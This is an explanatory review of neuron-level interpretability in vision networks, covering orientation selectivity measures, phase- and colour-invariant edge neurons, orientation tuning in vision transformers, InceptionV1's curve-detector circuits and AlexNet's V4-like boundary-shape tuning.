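Nothing outside a neuron's receptive field affects its activation, so identical patches produce identical activations, even if one comes from a clock and the other from a zebra. This is true at every depth, but it matters little when the receptive field covers a whole animal, because no patch of a clock would match the animal. An 11 × 11 patch covers only about 0.25% of AlexNet's 224 × 224 input, so closely matching patches appear in many classes.

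An edge-selective neuron's response can still vary with class, because the patches from different classes contain different kinds of edges. A zebra's coat has several parallel stripes, which may activate a Gabor-like neuron more strongly than the single border of a plate. If the neuron is sensitive to colour as well as orientation, its response also depends on which colours usually meet at the edges of objects in a class.

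Suppose an edge neuron outputs 10 for a blue-and-orange edge and 4 for a green-and-brown edge of equal contrast. If 60% of the edges in aeroplane photographs are blue and orange and the rest are green and brown, the neuron's mean activation on those edges is 7.6. In frog photographs, where perhaps 10% are blue and orange, the mean is 4.6. The difference would disappear if the two sets of edges were matched for colour.

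Training can also favour a filter because it helps with particular classes, especially when there are few classes. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found green, blue and red detectors in the first layer. They suggest that green might help to predict frogs and deer, blue to predict birds, aeroplanes and ships, and red to predict cars.

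### The orientation selectivity index

To compare edge neurons with one another, researchers reduce each tuning curve to a single number. The usual choice is the orientation selectivity index, or OSI, which compares the response at the preferred orientation with the response at right angles to it:

OSI = (R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth).

It is 0 for equal responses and 1 when the orthogonal stimulus produces no response. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, warn that papers also use a version with R_pref alone in the denominator, which gives larger values for the same cell. Another measure uses the whole tuning curve:

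L = |Σ R(θₖ) · exp(2iθₖ)| / Σ R(θₖ).

This formula represents each response as an arrow whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the stimulus angle. It then adds the arrows and divides the length of the total by the sum of the responses. Doubling the angle is necessary because a bar at 180° is the same as a bar at 0°. L equals 1 minus the circular variance, and some papers call L the "vector OSI".

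For full-contrast edges with the bright side to the right, the tuning curve of the −1, 0, +1 filter is 0 at 0° (horizontal), 2 at 45°, 3 at 90° (vertical) and 2 at 135°. The OSI is (3 − 0) / (3 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value. For the vector measure, the doubled angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The arrows for the two diagonals cancel, leaving a total of length 3, and dividing by the sum of the responses gives 3/7, or about 0.43. The vector measure is lower because it includes the responses to diagonals, which are two-thirds as strong as the response to verticals and which the OSI leaves out.

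A third number, the half-width at half-height, is how far the stimulus must turn from the preferred orientation to halve the response. For this filter it is more than 45°, since the response at 45° from vertical is still 2 out of 3.

The simple ratio also overstates the selectivity of noisy cells. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference, averaged ten noisy trials for each direction of movement, and got 0.58 with the version that divides by R_pref alone. The ratio treats the largest response as the preferred one, so chance differences count as selectivity. The vector measure was much closer to the true value of zero. Most trained networks don't have this noise, but an experimenter who tries many phases and stripe widths and reports the best one introduces the same kind of bias.

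### Edge neurons that ignore phase

The −1, 0, +1 filter missed the edge with reversed contrast. A later neuron can detect it by adding the outputs of the filter and its negative, each after a ReLU. The sum is 1.8 whichever side of the edge is bright. Some second-layer neurons in InceptionV1 work this way. The first-layer Gabor filters mostly come in pairs that are negatives of each other, and these neurons have positive weights from both members of a pair. They therefore resemble complex cells, which respond to an oriented edge across a range of positions.

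The phase of a striped pattern is its position within the receptive field. When the stripes shift in phase by an angle δ from the position that gives the strongest response, a Gabor filter's output is proportional to cos δ, so after the ReLU it is zero for half of all phases. The energy model, a standard description of complex cells, adds the squared outputs of two Gabor filters with phases 90° apart. Because cos²δ + sin²δ = 1, the sum is the same at every phase.

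Ordinary feature visualisation can miss phase invariance. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis et al., 2018) showed this with an approximately phase-invariant model cell that pools several simple cells. The cell's response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase, yet four out of six visualisations started from different noise converged on the same image. A researcher who saw only those four would mistake the model cell for a simple cell.

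Cadena and colleagues therefore synthesised a batch of images at once, optimising for high activation, resemblance to natural images, and a large distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They used this smallest distance instead of the average because images clustered at two opposite phases can be far apart on average and still leave out everything in between. They gradually increased the weight on the distance, stopping before the average activation fell below 90% of the maximum. A neuron was more invariant if the resulting images differed more.

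They applied this to VGG-19, a 2014 network with 19 layers of weights, trained on ImageNet. In its fifth convolutional layer, all 256 neurons were more invariant than neurons in a copy of the network with random weights, so the invariance results from training and not just from the architecture. The procedure made the 256 neurons' images at least twice as distinct, and in some cases a hundred times as distinct, while reducing activation by no more than 10%.

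To test for phase invariance, they synthesised a texture twice as wide as the neuron's receptive field and measured the neuron's activation on crops from all over it. Some neurons stayed near their maximum on every crop. One of these responds to a dark grid on a lighter background regardless of the grid's position or rotation. It is phase-invariant like a complex cell but not selective for orientation, so the two properties need separate tests. Other neurons needed a shape in a definite place and tolerated only small local shifts of its parts, as a corner detector would if it combined two complex cells.

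ResNet-50, a 2015 network whose "skip connections" add a layer's input to its output, learned the same classes with comparable accuracy, but its early layers contained almost no neurons that passed the phase test. Training on labels can therefore produce phase-invariant early neurons, but a network can classify objects about as well without them.

### Edge neurons that depend on colour

A neuron that detected edges in general would respond to both a red-green border and a blue-yellow one. Le and Kayal prove that a single linear filter cannot do this. If the two halves of a patch differ by Δr, Δg and Δb in the three colour channels, swapping the halves changes the sign of all three differences, but the patch still contains an edge. A patch of random noise, with no edge, has differences close to zero. If a linear filter outputs b + s for the original edge, it outputs b − s for the swapped edge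 and about b for the noise. The noise response lies about midway between the other two, so no threshold puts both edges on one side and the noise on the other.

They confirmed this by training small networks to separate 45° edges of random colours from noise in 5 × 5 patches. A single neuron was right 50% of the time after 1,000 updates, no better than chance. Networks with one, two and three filters in a hidden layer reached accuracies of 92.0%, 98.5% and 99.9%. Three first-layer filters are therefore enough for a second-layer neuron to detect such edges in nearly any colour.

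Training on photographs did not produce such neurons that early. In VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, Le and Kayal tested every neuron of the first five convolutional layers on randomly coloured edges at several angles. They gave each neuron the threshold that suited it best, so these figures for the best neuron in each layer are upper limits:

| Convolutional layer | Receptive field | Best accuracy, lowest to highest across angles |
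|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 56% |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 60–63% |
| 3 | 9 × 9 | 87–98% |
| 4 | 11 × 11 | 82–97% |
| 5 | 15 × 15 | 81–93% |

The paper's text gives ImageNet as the training set for this network, but the caption of the results gives CIFAR-10. Colour-tolerant edge neurons occur from the third layer on, but they are a minority. Of the neurons tested, 18% separated edges of some orientation from noise with at least 75% accuracy. Random colours are also a harsher test than photographs. In a photograph, the shaded side of an edge is usually darker in all three channels, so training seldom penalises a neuron for failing on unusual colour combinations.

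The dependence on colour can lower accuracy when colours change. A small VGG network classified 82.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 32.7% of their negatives. Le and Kayal then replaced the first layer with neurons that subtract the average of each colour channel, apply the same weights to all three channels and add up the absolute values. This network classified 77.5% of the originals and 76.3% of the negatives correctly. The ordinary network's edge neurons detected edges almost as accurately as the replacements, but their activation varied about twice as much with the colour of the edge.

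### Orientation in vision transformers

These results come from convolutional networks of 2012 to 2015, whose small filters give early neurons small receptive fields. Vision transformers, now the standard image encoders for many tasks, lack this restriction. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of blocks, each of which can mix information from all parts of the image. In August 2026, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues examined in *IRIS* whether such networks still become selective for orientation.

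They used 720 full-contrast Gabor patterns as stimuli, covering 36 orientations 5° apart, four phases and five stripe widths. They recorded activations at nine depths, from the first block to the last, and averaged them over the patches of the image. The activations passed between blocks don't divide naturally into neurons, so for most of the unit-by-unit measurements they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. It represents the layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of 2,048, much as Olshausen and Field's algorithm did with pixels. They trained the autoencoders on randomly rotated versions of 256 photographs, because natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones.

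Mohan and colleagues then calculated four measures:

- The representational similarity score treats the layer as a whole. It is the correlation, over all pairs of stimuli, between how different their activations are and how different their orientations are.
- The vector OSI, defined as L above, gives the selectivity of a single feature. The researchers first combined the four phases by taking the root of the mean squared response, as in the energy model, and then kept the stripe width that gave the highest value.
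- The recruitment score is the share of features whose vector OSI is higher than chance. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the orientation labels and again kept the best of the five stripe widths, which corrects for the bias of choosing the best. At their threshold, about 5% of unselective features would still pass.
- The half-width at half-height comes from a bell-shaped curve fitted to the responses of each selective feature, r(θ) = b + A · exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ_pref) − 1]). A larger κ means a sharper curve, and κ = 2 gives a half-width of about 25°.

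In most models, the similarity score rose over the early blocks and then fell. The recruitment score was also higher in the earlier layers. The selective features typically had half-widths between 15° and 40°, the range that Mohan and colleagues take as typical of V1. Orientation selectivity thus doesn't require small filters or copies of one filter at every position.

The depth at which the similarity score peaked varied with the training objective. The comparison included DeiT III, trained on class labels; OpenCLIP, trained to match pictures with captions; and the DINO models, trained to give consistent descriptions of different views of an image. The DINO models kept a high score to about 60% of their depth. In AIMv2, which learns to predict the next piece of its input, the score fell sharply after about 10%. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising in the last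 block. Filling in missing pixels requires knowing which way the edges run, which may be why MAE still encodes edge orientation that late.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than data or architecture. However, they controlled for data only among networks trained on captions, and AIMv2 and MAE are each the only example of their objective. AIMv2's early collapse may also be partly due to its shape. It is the only family that grows by widening its blocks instead of adding more, and its curve changed greatly with size. In the other families, small and large models had nearly identical curves once depth was expressed as a fraction of the total.

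They also followed one OpenCLIP model through training, this time using the neurons inside its blocks. Early layers became selective for orientation in the first part of training. By the end, early and middle layers had more selective neurons than in an untrained copy, while deep layers were less selective. The stimuli were all artificial, so the study doesn't test whether selectivity for orientation stays the same across classes of natural photographs.

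A layer's activations can still carry the orientation of a stimulus after the layer's similarity score falls. Mohan and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates orientation from the activations and tested it on stimuli left out of the fit. It accounted for more than 95% of the variation in every model and at every depth they examined, including layers where the score had already dropped. In the deeper layers, the orientation of the stripes no longer determines which images produce similar activations.

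## Neurons selective for curves

A curve changes direction steadily along its length, so detecting one requires combining several edge detectors at neighbouring places. Ten neurons in InceptionV1 seem to do this. They are in module mixed3b, or 3b for short, which follows three ordinary convolutional layers and one other module. The 2020 study that separated the claims of causality, generality, purity and family examined these ten neurons.

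They chose curves because a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, and hardly anyone disputes that first layers contain edge filters. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can vary one property at a time, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels for a person to trace a neuron's inputs all the way back. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether neurons in such networks correspond to describable properties of images at all, and the ten neurons were meant as a test case for sceptics.

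### Synthesised images

The first experiment, feature visualisation, produced curves for all ten neurons, each in a different orientation. The two sides of a curve had bright, opposite hues, which suggests that a change of colour across the border increases the neurons' response. Short lines also stuck out at right angles all along the curve.

The researchers then added a diversity term, which rewards differences between the images in a batch. If a neuron responded about equally to curves and dog faces, this term should produce some images of dog faces. The images still showed curves every time.

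This is good evidence of causality. It is weaker evidence of purity, because the optimiser searches only near the top of the neuron's range.

### What neuron 3b:379 responds to in photographs

To cover the rest of the range, the researchers looked at responses to ImageNet photographs. Part of this work was slow and manual, so they concentrated on one neuron, number 379 in the module (3b:379).

They recorded its pre-activation, which is the weighted sum plus the bias, before the ReLU. Negative values show how far the neuron was from firing. The mean was about −200, and the neuron fired in only 11% of cases. Among those, the frequency falls off exponentially, so each fixed increase in activation divides the number of cases by roughly the same factor. Random samples from different parts of the range looked like this:

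| Pre-activation | What the images typically contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the synthesised one |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly off in orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation |

The many clocks among the strongest images left open whether the neuron was responding to the rim or the numerals. The researchers addressed this with attribution, which divides a response among its causes. It's simple here because the pre-activation is a sum over neurons in the previous module, 3a:

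z = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ.

The term wᵢhᵢ is the exact contribution of input i. For each photograph, the researchers took the absolute values of these contributions and synthesised an image that activates the same inputs in the same proportions. Because they used absolute values, the image also showed inputs that had lowered the response. The curves in these images matched those in the photographs, so the researchers concluded that the curves had caused the responses.

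### Labels made without sight of the activations

One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. They drew the same number of images at random from each band of 100 units of activation, so that the sample contained rare strong responses as well as common weak ones. He used four labels:

- "curve", if a curve with about the right orientation crossed most of the image;
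- "imperfect curve", if it had at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in it;
- "unrelated", if there was no curve;
- "opposing curve", if the curve was more than 45° from the preferred orientation.

The labels corresponded well to different ranges of activation, and the strongest responses were highly selective for curves. But many images that the labeller hadn't marked as curves or imperfect curves also made the neuron fire. In many of these, the attribution images showed a faint curve that he had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The researchers suggest that the neuron may detect such curves better than a person can.

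Attribution is weak evidence that a patch contains a faint curve. The inputs that excite 3b:379 are largely neurons for lines and simpler curves, so an image synthesised from them will contain curved strokes for almost any photograph. Noise that made the neuron misfire would act through the same inputs, so its attribution image could also show a "faint curve". A better test would be to erase the supposed curve and check whether the activation falls by more than it does after an equally large change elsewhere in the patch. Having several people label the images would also help, since this experiment relies solely on one author's judgement.

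### Why most weak firings are not to clear curves

The labelled sample contains far more strong activations than ordinary photographs do. Weighting each band of activation by how often it occurs in ImageNet corrects for this, but makes the strong responses too rare to see on the plot. Most firings are weak, and only a small fraction of the weak ones are responses to clear curves.

Some weak activations are to be expected because bent edges, corners and slightly curved outlines are much more common than clean curves of the right size and orientation. These shapes partly match what the neuron responds to, and some match well enough to push its pre-activation just above zero.

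The weighted plot also seems to show that the neuron responds weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. Labelling errors could produce this result even if the neuron detected curves very well. Suppose that 100,000 patches include 100 clear curves, all of which strongly activate the neuron, and 89,000 patches that don't activate it. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of those 89,000 as curves, that adds 890 false curves, and the neuron appears to miss about 90% of all curves. The researchers left out a precision-recall curve because such errors could dominate the estimated recall.

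They proposed a different measure, which weights each activation by its size as well as its frequency. The neuron's expected output is the sum of r · p(r) over all activations r, where p(r) is how often r occurs. One can then ask what share of this total comes from images with each label. Here is an invented example with 1,100 firings:

| Activation | Firings | Share that are to curves | Total output | Output due to curves |
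|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 20% | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| 200 | 90 | 80% | 18,000 | 14,400 |
| 600 | 10 | 100% | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Only 26% of these firings are responses to curves, but they account for 44% of the output. The exponential shape of the real distribution has a similar effect. If firings follow an exponential distribution exactly, the strongest 19% supply half of the expected output, and the strongest 5% supply a fifth.

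Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the expected output of 3b:379. The researchers consider this consistent with a curve detector, and attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

The measure is reasonable because a neuron in the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 10 affects its sum a tenth as much as an activation of 100. The measure may even understate the importance of strong responses, because max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each block.

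Still, the 55% figure only partly resolves the worry. According to the labels, the other 45% of the output comes from images without a suitable curve, and the experiment can't show how much of that is labelling error. The measure also doesn't count missed curves, because a neuron that doesn't fire adds nothing to the expected output. A neuron that fired for only one curve in ten and never for anything else would score 100%. The photographs do establish that a strong activation of 3b:379 reliably indicates a curve at its preferred orientation, but a weak activation is much less reliable.

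### Rotated and drawn curves

Photographs rarely contain the exact curve an experiment needs, so the researchers next rotated images and plotted the responses of all ten neurons on shared axes. They called this plot a joint tuning curve. An edge looks the same after a half turn apart from its contrast, but a curve that bulged upwards now bulges downwards, so the orientations of curves span a full 360°. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose.

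They then drew curves from scratch, varying orientation and curvature. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, so it can activate strongly without a clock in the image. The drawings that activated it most had about the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's synthesised image.

When activation was plotted against orientation and curvature, the responses filled a triangle. Nearly straight curves activated a neuron only in a narrow range of orientations, while tightly bent curves activated it over a much wider range. This is because a tighter arc of the same length contains more directions, so some part of it matches the neuron's preferred curve over a wider range of rotations. An arc of length L and radius R turns through L/R radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through about 29° if its radius is 120 pixels and about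 115° if its radius is 30.

The neurons therefore respond to curves of many radii, and even partially to a straight edge in the right orientation. This means they may respond to any shape with a border in the right direction. The researchers couldn't test every shape, so they tested angles, which have two straight sides and no arc.

The neurons responded to angles in two narrow bands, where one side of the angle lined up with the tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, at the angle that most resembled the curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps, and with each step the strongest response increased and the space between the bands filled in further. A neuron that needed only a border in the right direction would not respond more to a rounder corner, so these neurons also respond to roundness.

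With drawings, the researchers could also change colour and compare outlined shapes with filled ones. They report that these changes made little difference, as they had seen in photographs, and describe the neurons as largely invariant to colour, brightness and texture. This differs greatly from the early edge neurons, many of which failed on unusual colours. The researchers don't summarise the remaining differences in a single number, so it's hard to compare this invariance with that of other neurons.

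### How earlier layers build a curve neuron

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), by most of the same researchers, traces the connections that produce these responses to work out from the weights how the network detects curves. *Zoom In*, an article in the same series, uses "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them.

The network builds curve neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah describes the sequence in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly summary of AI alignment research. Gabor filters combine into neurons for rough lines, which he calls "proto-lines". These combine into neurons for lines and early curves, which then combine into the curve neurons in layer 3b. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from simpler neurons along the tangent of the shape it detects.

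A curve that bulges upwards rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. Imagine a neuron with inputs from line neurons at those three places. It has a weight of +1 from "rising" on the left, from "level" in the middle and from "falling" on the right. It has a weight of −1 from "falling" on the left and from "rising" on the right, and its bias is −0.5. If each line neuron outputs 1 for its own line and 0 otherwise, the results are:

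| Pattern | Left | Middle | Right | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve bulging upwards | rising | level | falling | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Angle pointing upwards | rising | none | falling | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight level edge | level | level | level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blank patch | none | none | none | −0.5 | 0 |
| Curve bulging downwards | falling | level | rising | −1.5 | 0 |

Like the real neurons, this toy neuron responds most strongly to the right curve, less to an angle and weakly to a straight edge, and its pre-activation is lowest for a curve that faces the wrong way. In InceptionV1, the activations from 3a are never negative, so an input can push the pre-activation below the bias only through a negative weight. The strongly negative values for opposing curves therefore suggest that negative weights inhibit the neuron.

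The neurons in the intermediate layers fit this account. The third convolutional layer contains small "concentric curve" neurons, which respond best to several nested curves of increasing radius. The researchers believe that these help later neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. The layer's curve neurons also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, which the researchers call an "echo". The curve neurons in 3a still have echoes, but those in 3b don't. Negative weights from neurons for the opposite orientation would remove an echo, as they do in the table.

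One description covers all ten neurons, because rotating the positions and directions of the line neurons by the same angle gives the weights for a curve at another orientation. The researchers call this equivariance, meaning that the neurons are rotated copies of one another and so are the circuits that feed them. The architecture does not require it, since a convolutional network copies filters across positions but not across angles. Shah estimates that equivariance reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

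### A curve detector with weights set by hand

If this account of the circuit is right, someone who knows it should be able to build a curve detector without training it. One of the researchers did so, choosing the weights without looking at those in InceptionV1. Olah explained in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Shah says the network has around 50,000 parameters.

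The researchers gave the hand-made and learned neurons the same drawn curves and compared their activations. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-made neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. However, the hand-made neurons were less robust. Shah notes that the hand-made detector, unlike the learned one, couldn't handle changes in colour and texture.

The philosopher Marcin Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats the hand-made curve circuit as a model case of explaining a mechanism by taking it apart and rebuilding it. He takes the close match to indicate that the researchers correctly identified how the learned circuit is organised. That's fair for the geometry, since an incorrect account would be unlikely to produce a working detector across five layers with so many weights to get wrong. But drawn curves don't test how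 the network handles a brown curve on green, or the outline of a furry animal. The learned circuit must contain something the hand-made one lacks that it needs to detect curves in ordinary photographs.

Matching the learned neurons' activations on drawn curves is also a weaker result than successfully replacing those neurons. Testing a replacement would involve putting the hand-made neurons into InceptionV1 and counting how many photographs the network still classifies correctly. The lack of robustness to colour and texture suggests that the network would lose some accuracy, but the comparison on drawn curves doesn't measure how much.

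A circuit diagram that a person reads from the weights shows a few connections and leaves out all the others. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies the choice. They score every connection between two channels by its estimated effect on a chosen neuron, set the low-scoring connections to zero, and correlate the neuron's new activations with the original ones over 2,000 ImageNet images.

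Researchers tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including an Inception model, and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the relevant connections. Choosing connections by gradient-based scores preserved the neurons' responses better than keeping the largest weights. Some neurons kept nearly the same response with very few connections, and others didn't. Applying the same procedure to neuron 3b:379 could measure how much of its response depends on connections the published account leaves out.

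### Gaps between orientations

The ten neurons don't cover all orientations equally. Their tuning curves, plotted around a circle, leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers point out that 3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which each respond to curves at two orientations and help fill the gaps. The gaps weaken the claim that the ten neurons form a complete family, but not the claim that each one detects curves.

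In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that are not apparent in individual neurons. These detectors cover some of the orientations missing from the known curve neurons.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced the separate dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder with small blocks of elements. Each block switches on or off as a whole, and the activations inside an active block can vary continuously. With this method they found that InceptionV1's curve neurons all read from a single "curve manifold", a smooth surface or line in a layer's activation space along which a property such as orientation changes gradually.

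The simplest version would be a ring. If a layer encodes a curve at orientation θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), a neuron with preferred orientation θₖ can compute

cos θ · cos θₖ + sin θ · sin θₖ = cos(θ − θₖ),

which peaks at θₖ and falls off smoothly on both sides. A bias and a ReLU then cut off the lower part and leave a single bump. Any number of neurons could read the same ring at different angles. Fel and colleagues also found additional Fourier modes, which are components that vary with 2θ, 3θ and so on. Adding such components can make the bumps narrower than a plain cosine.

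If the network represents the orientation of a curve as a continuous quantity, the number ten has no special significance, and the network may detect curves whose orientations fall between two neurons' peaks. Each neuron would still be selective for curves in its own range of orientations.

### Combing and fragility

The short perpendicular lines in the synthesised images reflect a real preference of the curve neurons, which respond somewhat more to a curve with small lines sticking out of it, inwards or outwards. Neurons for straight lines have the same preference. When the researchers used the curve neurons to trace the outlines in a photograph, unwanted perpendicular strokes appeared along the traced edges.

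They offer several explanations for this "combing" and favour none. Many man-made curves have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. The preference might help the network detect fur, or perpendicular lines might contrast more strongly with the curve. It could also be a by-product of how earlier layers distinguish a single line from a repeating texture.

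More seriously, barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawn curves sometimes changed a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. These jumps appear as thin wisps on the map of activations. The researchers found similar fragility in other families of neurons, as early as the Gabor-like neurons of the second layer. They varied only orientation and curvature, and suspected that changing pixels freely would produce worse cases. The neurons therefore detect many kinds of typical curves, but an adversary could probably find exceptions.

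### Tests of class independence that are still missing

The study didn't break down responses by class label, so it didn't test whether the neurons are selective for curves within every class or respond equally across classes. The hand-labelled sample was too small to test either, because it has just over 800 images and ImageNet has a thousand classes.

The drawn curves come closest to testing whether the neurons respond to curves regardless of class. A neuron that responded to clocks and not to curves, or only to a curve and a clock together, would not have responded to the drawings. But a drawing on a blank background belongs to no class, so the drawings don't show whether a neuron responds less to the same curve on a zebra than on a plate, or whether something common in one class suppresses the response.

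A feature-by-class table could show whether a curve neuron responds equally to identical arcs pasted into photographs of many classes. Combing is a reason to expect small differences. The marks around a clock face point towards its rim, so the rim might activate 3b:379 slightly more than the edge of a plain plate of the same size and contrast.

The same table would be informative in the next module, 4a, where the researchers found it hard to say whether neurons detect shapes or objects. Neuron 4a:406 seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers think it is better described as detecting tilted circles in three dimensions, though they call this partly a matter of judgement. If the neuron responds to the slanted rim itself, a drawn ellipse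 or a tilted coin should activate it as strongly as a cup does.

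## Neurons selective for circles and boundary shapes

An arc that bulges upwards can be the top of a ball or the underside of a stone arch. The ball's outline is convex there, and the arch's is concave. InceptionV1's curve neurons should respond to both, since brightness and colour have little effect on their responses. In monkeys, many cells in area V4 respond to only one of the two, and only at a particular place on an object's outline.

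Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for neurons like these in AlexNet. They showed the network, which had been trained only on photographs, the 362 drawn shapes that Pasupathy and Connor had used on V4 cells in 2001. They then analysed each neuron as a physiologist would analyse a cell.

### A model of boundary shape

The set contained 51 simple closed shapes, each shown at up to eight rotations. The shapes were drawn in white on black, and the largest circle was 32 pixels across, so every shape fit inside the receptive fields from the second layer on, with room to move. Counting each filter once, AlexNet has 22,096 neurons, of which 13% responded to no shape and 7% to just one. The researchers excluded neurons whose responses were much more or less sparse than those of V4 cells.

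The model that they fitted describes a shape as a list of points on its boundary. Each point j has a curvature cⱼ, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp tip, and an angular position aⱼ, which is its direction from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

R = k · maxⱼ [exp(−(cⱼ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(aⱼ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)].

The first factor is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curve for curvature, with its peak at μ_c and width σ_c. The second is a tuning curve for angular position, with its peak at μ_a and width σ_a. The constant k scales the response, which depends only on the boundary point that best matches both preferences. The physiologists call this the angular position and curvature (APC) model.

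The best fit for neuron 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer (Conv2-113), for example, has μ_c = 1.0, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 135° and σ_a = 23°, which describes a preference for sharp tips pointing to the upper left. The model predicts 59% of the maximum response for a blunter tip in the same place, with curvature 0.6, and 15% for a sharp tip pointing straight left.

To fit the model, the researchers tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the neuron's responses. The correlation for Conv2-113 was 0.78, so the model accounts for about 61% of the variance in the neuron's responses to the shapes.

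### Fits in trained, untrained and shuffled data

To see how well the model would fit by chance, the researchers shuffled each neuron's responses among the 362 shapes and fitted it again. They report that 99% of the shuffled fits had a correlation below 0.07, while 99% of the real fits were above it. A cutoff of 0.07 is surprisingly low, because chance typically produces correlations of about 0.05 with 362 shapes, and the procedure keeps the best of thousands of fits. If 0.07 is a squared correlation, the cutoff would be a correlation of about 0.26, still far below a typical real fit.

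The second control was an untrained AlexNet with random weights. Only 14% of its neurons had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in the trained network. A stack of random filters can therefore produce some moderate fits when shown closed shapes on a blank background, but the best fits require training.

The V4 data came from 109 cells in awake macaques. The cells' median correlation with the model was 0.48, somewhat lower than the median for each AlexNet layer from the second to the last. However, noise lowers the cells' correlations, because their firing varies from trial to trial, unlike AlexNet's responses, and the experimenters recorded only three to five trials per shape. For example, if a model's true correlation with a cell is 0.6 and noise makes up 36% of the variance in the averaged responses, the measured correlation is 0.6 × √0.64 = 0.48.

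After Pospisil and colleagues corrected for noise, the median fit to the boundary model was somewhat higher for V4 cells than for neurons in any AlexNet layer, although the ranges for V4 and AlexNet overlapped almost completely.

### The same preference at different positions

A V4 cell that prefers a tip at the upper left of a shape keeps that preference when the whole shape moves within its receptive field. A neuron that responds only to some pattern at a fixed spot can still fit the APC model well if every shape is centred. Conv2-113 is such a neuron. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to those at the centre.

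To express this in one number, the researchers defined a translation invariance score, TI. Let pᵢ be the list of a neuron's responses to all shapes at position i. Then

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ),

where both sums run over all pairs of different positions, Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. With only two positions, this is the ordinary correlation. With more, it gives little weight to positions where the neuron barely responds. Suppose that the standard deviations at three positions are 10, 10 and 1, that the first two lists correlate at 0.9, and that the third is unrelated to both. The average correlation is only 0.3, but TI is 90/120 = 0.75.

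Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes horizontally in steps of two pixels and compared the network's translation invariance (TI) with that of 39 V4 cells from a different experiment. TI rose strongly with depth. Only the last four layers, from Conv5 on, had medians near or above the V4 median, and correcting for noise did not change this. TI was much lower in the untrained network, even though it also uses max-pooling and repeats each filter across the image. So the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a single neuron keeps its preferences as a shape moves across its receptive field.

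The neuron that came closest to an ideal V4 cell was FC7-3591, in the last layer before the class outputs, with a TI of 0.91 and a fit of 0.77. The best V4 values were 0.97 and 0.80, but they came from different cells in different experiments. No one had measured both thoroughly in the same cells, so it's unknown how many V4 cells would beat the best AlexNet neurons on both.

The researchers also compared AlexNet neurons with V4 cells directly, without using the APC model. For each V4 cell, they chose the neuron whose responses matched best on four-fifths of the shapes and tested it on the rest. The AlexNet neuron was the better predictor for 53 of the 109 cells, and the APC model was better for the other 56. The difference was statistically significant for only 21 cells, split 10 to 11. When the researchers removed the part of a cell's response that the APC model explains, the median correlation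 with AlexNet neurons was only 0.29. A single AlexNet neuron therefore captures mostly the same part of a V4 cell's response as the APC model does.

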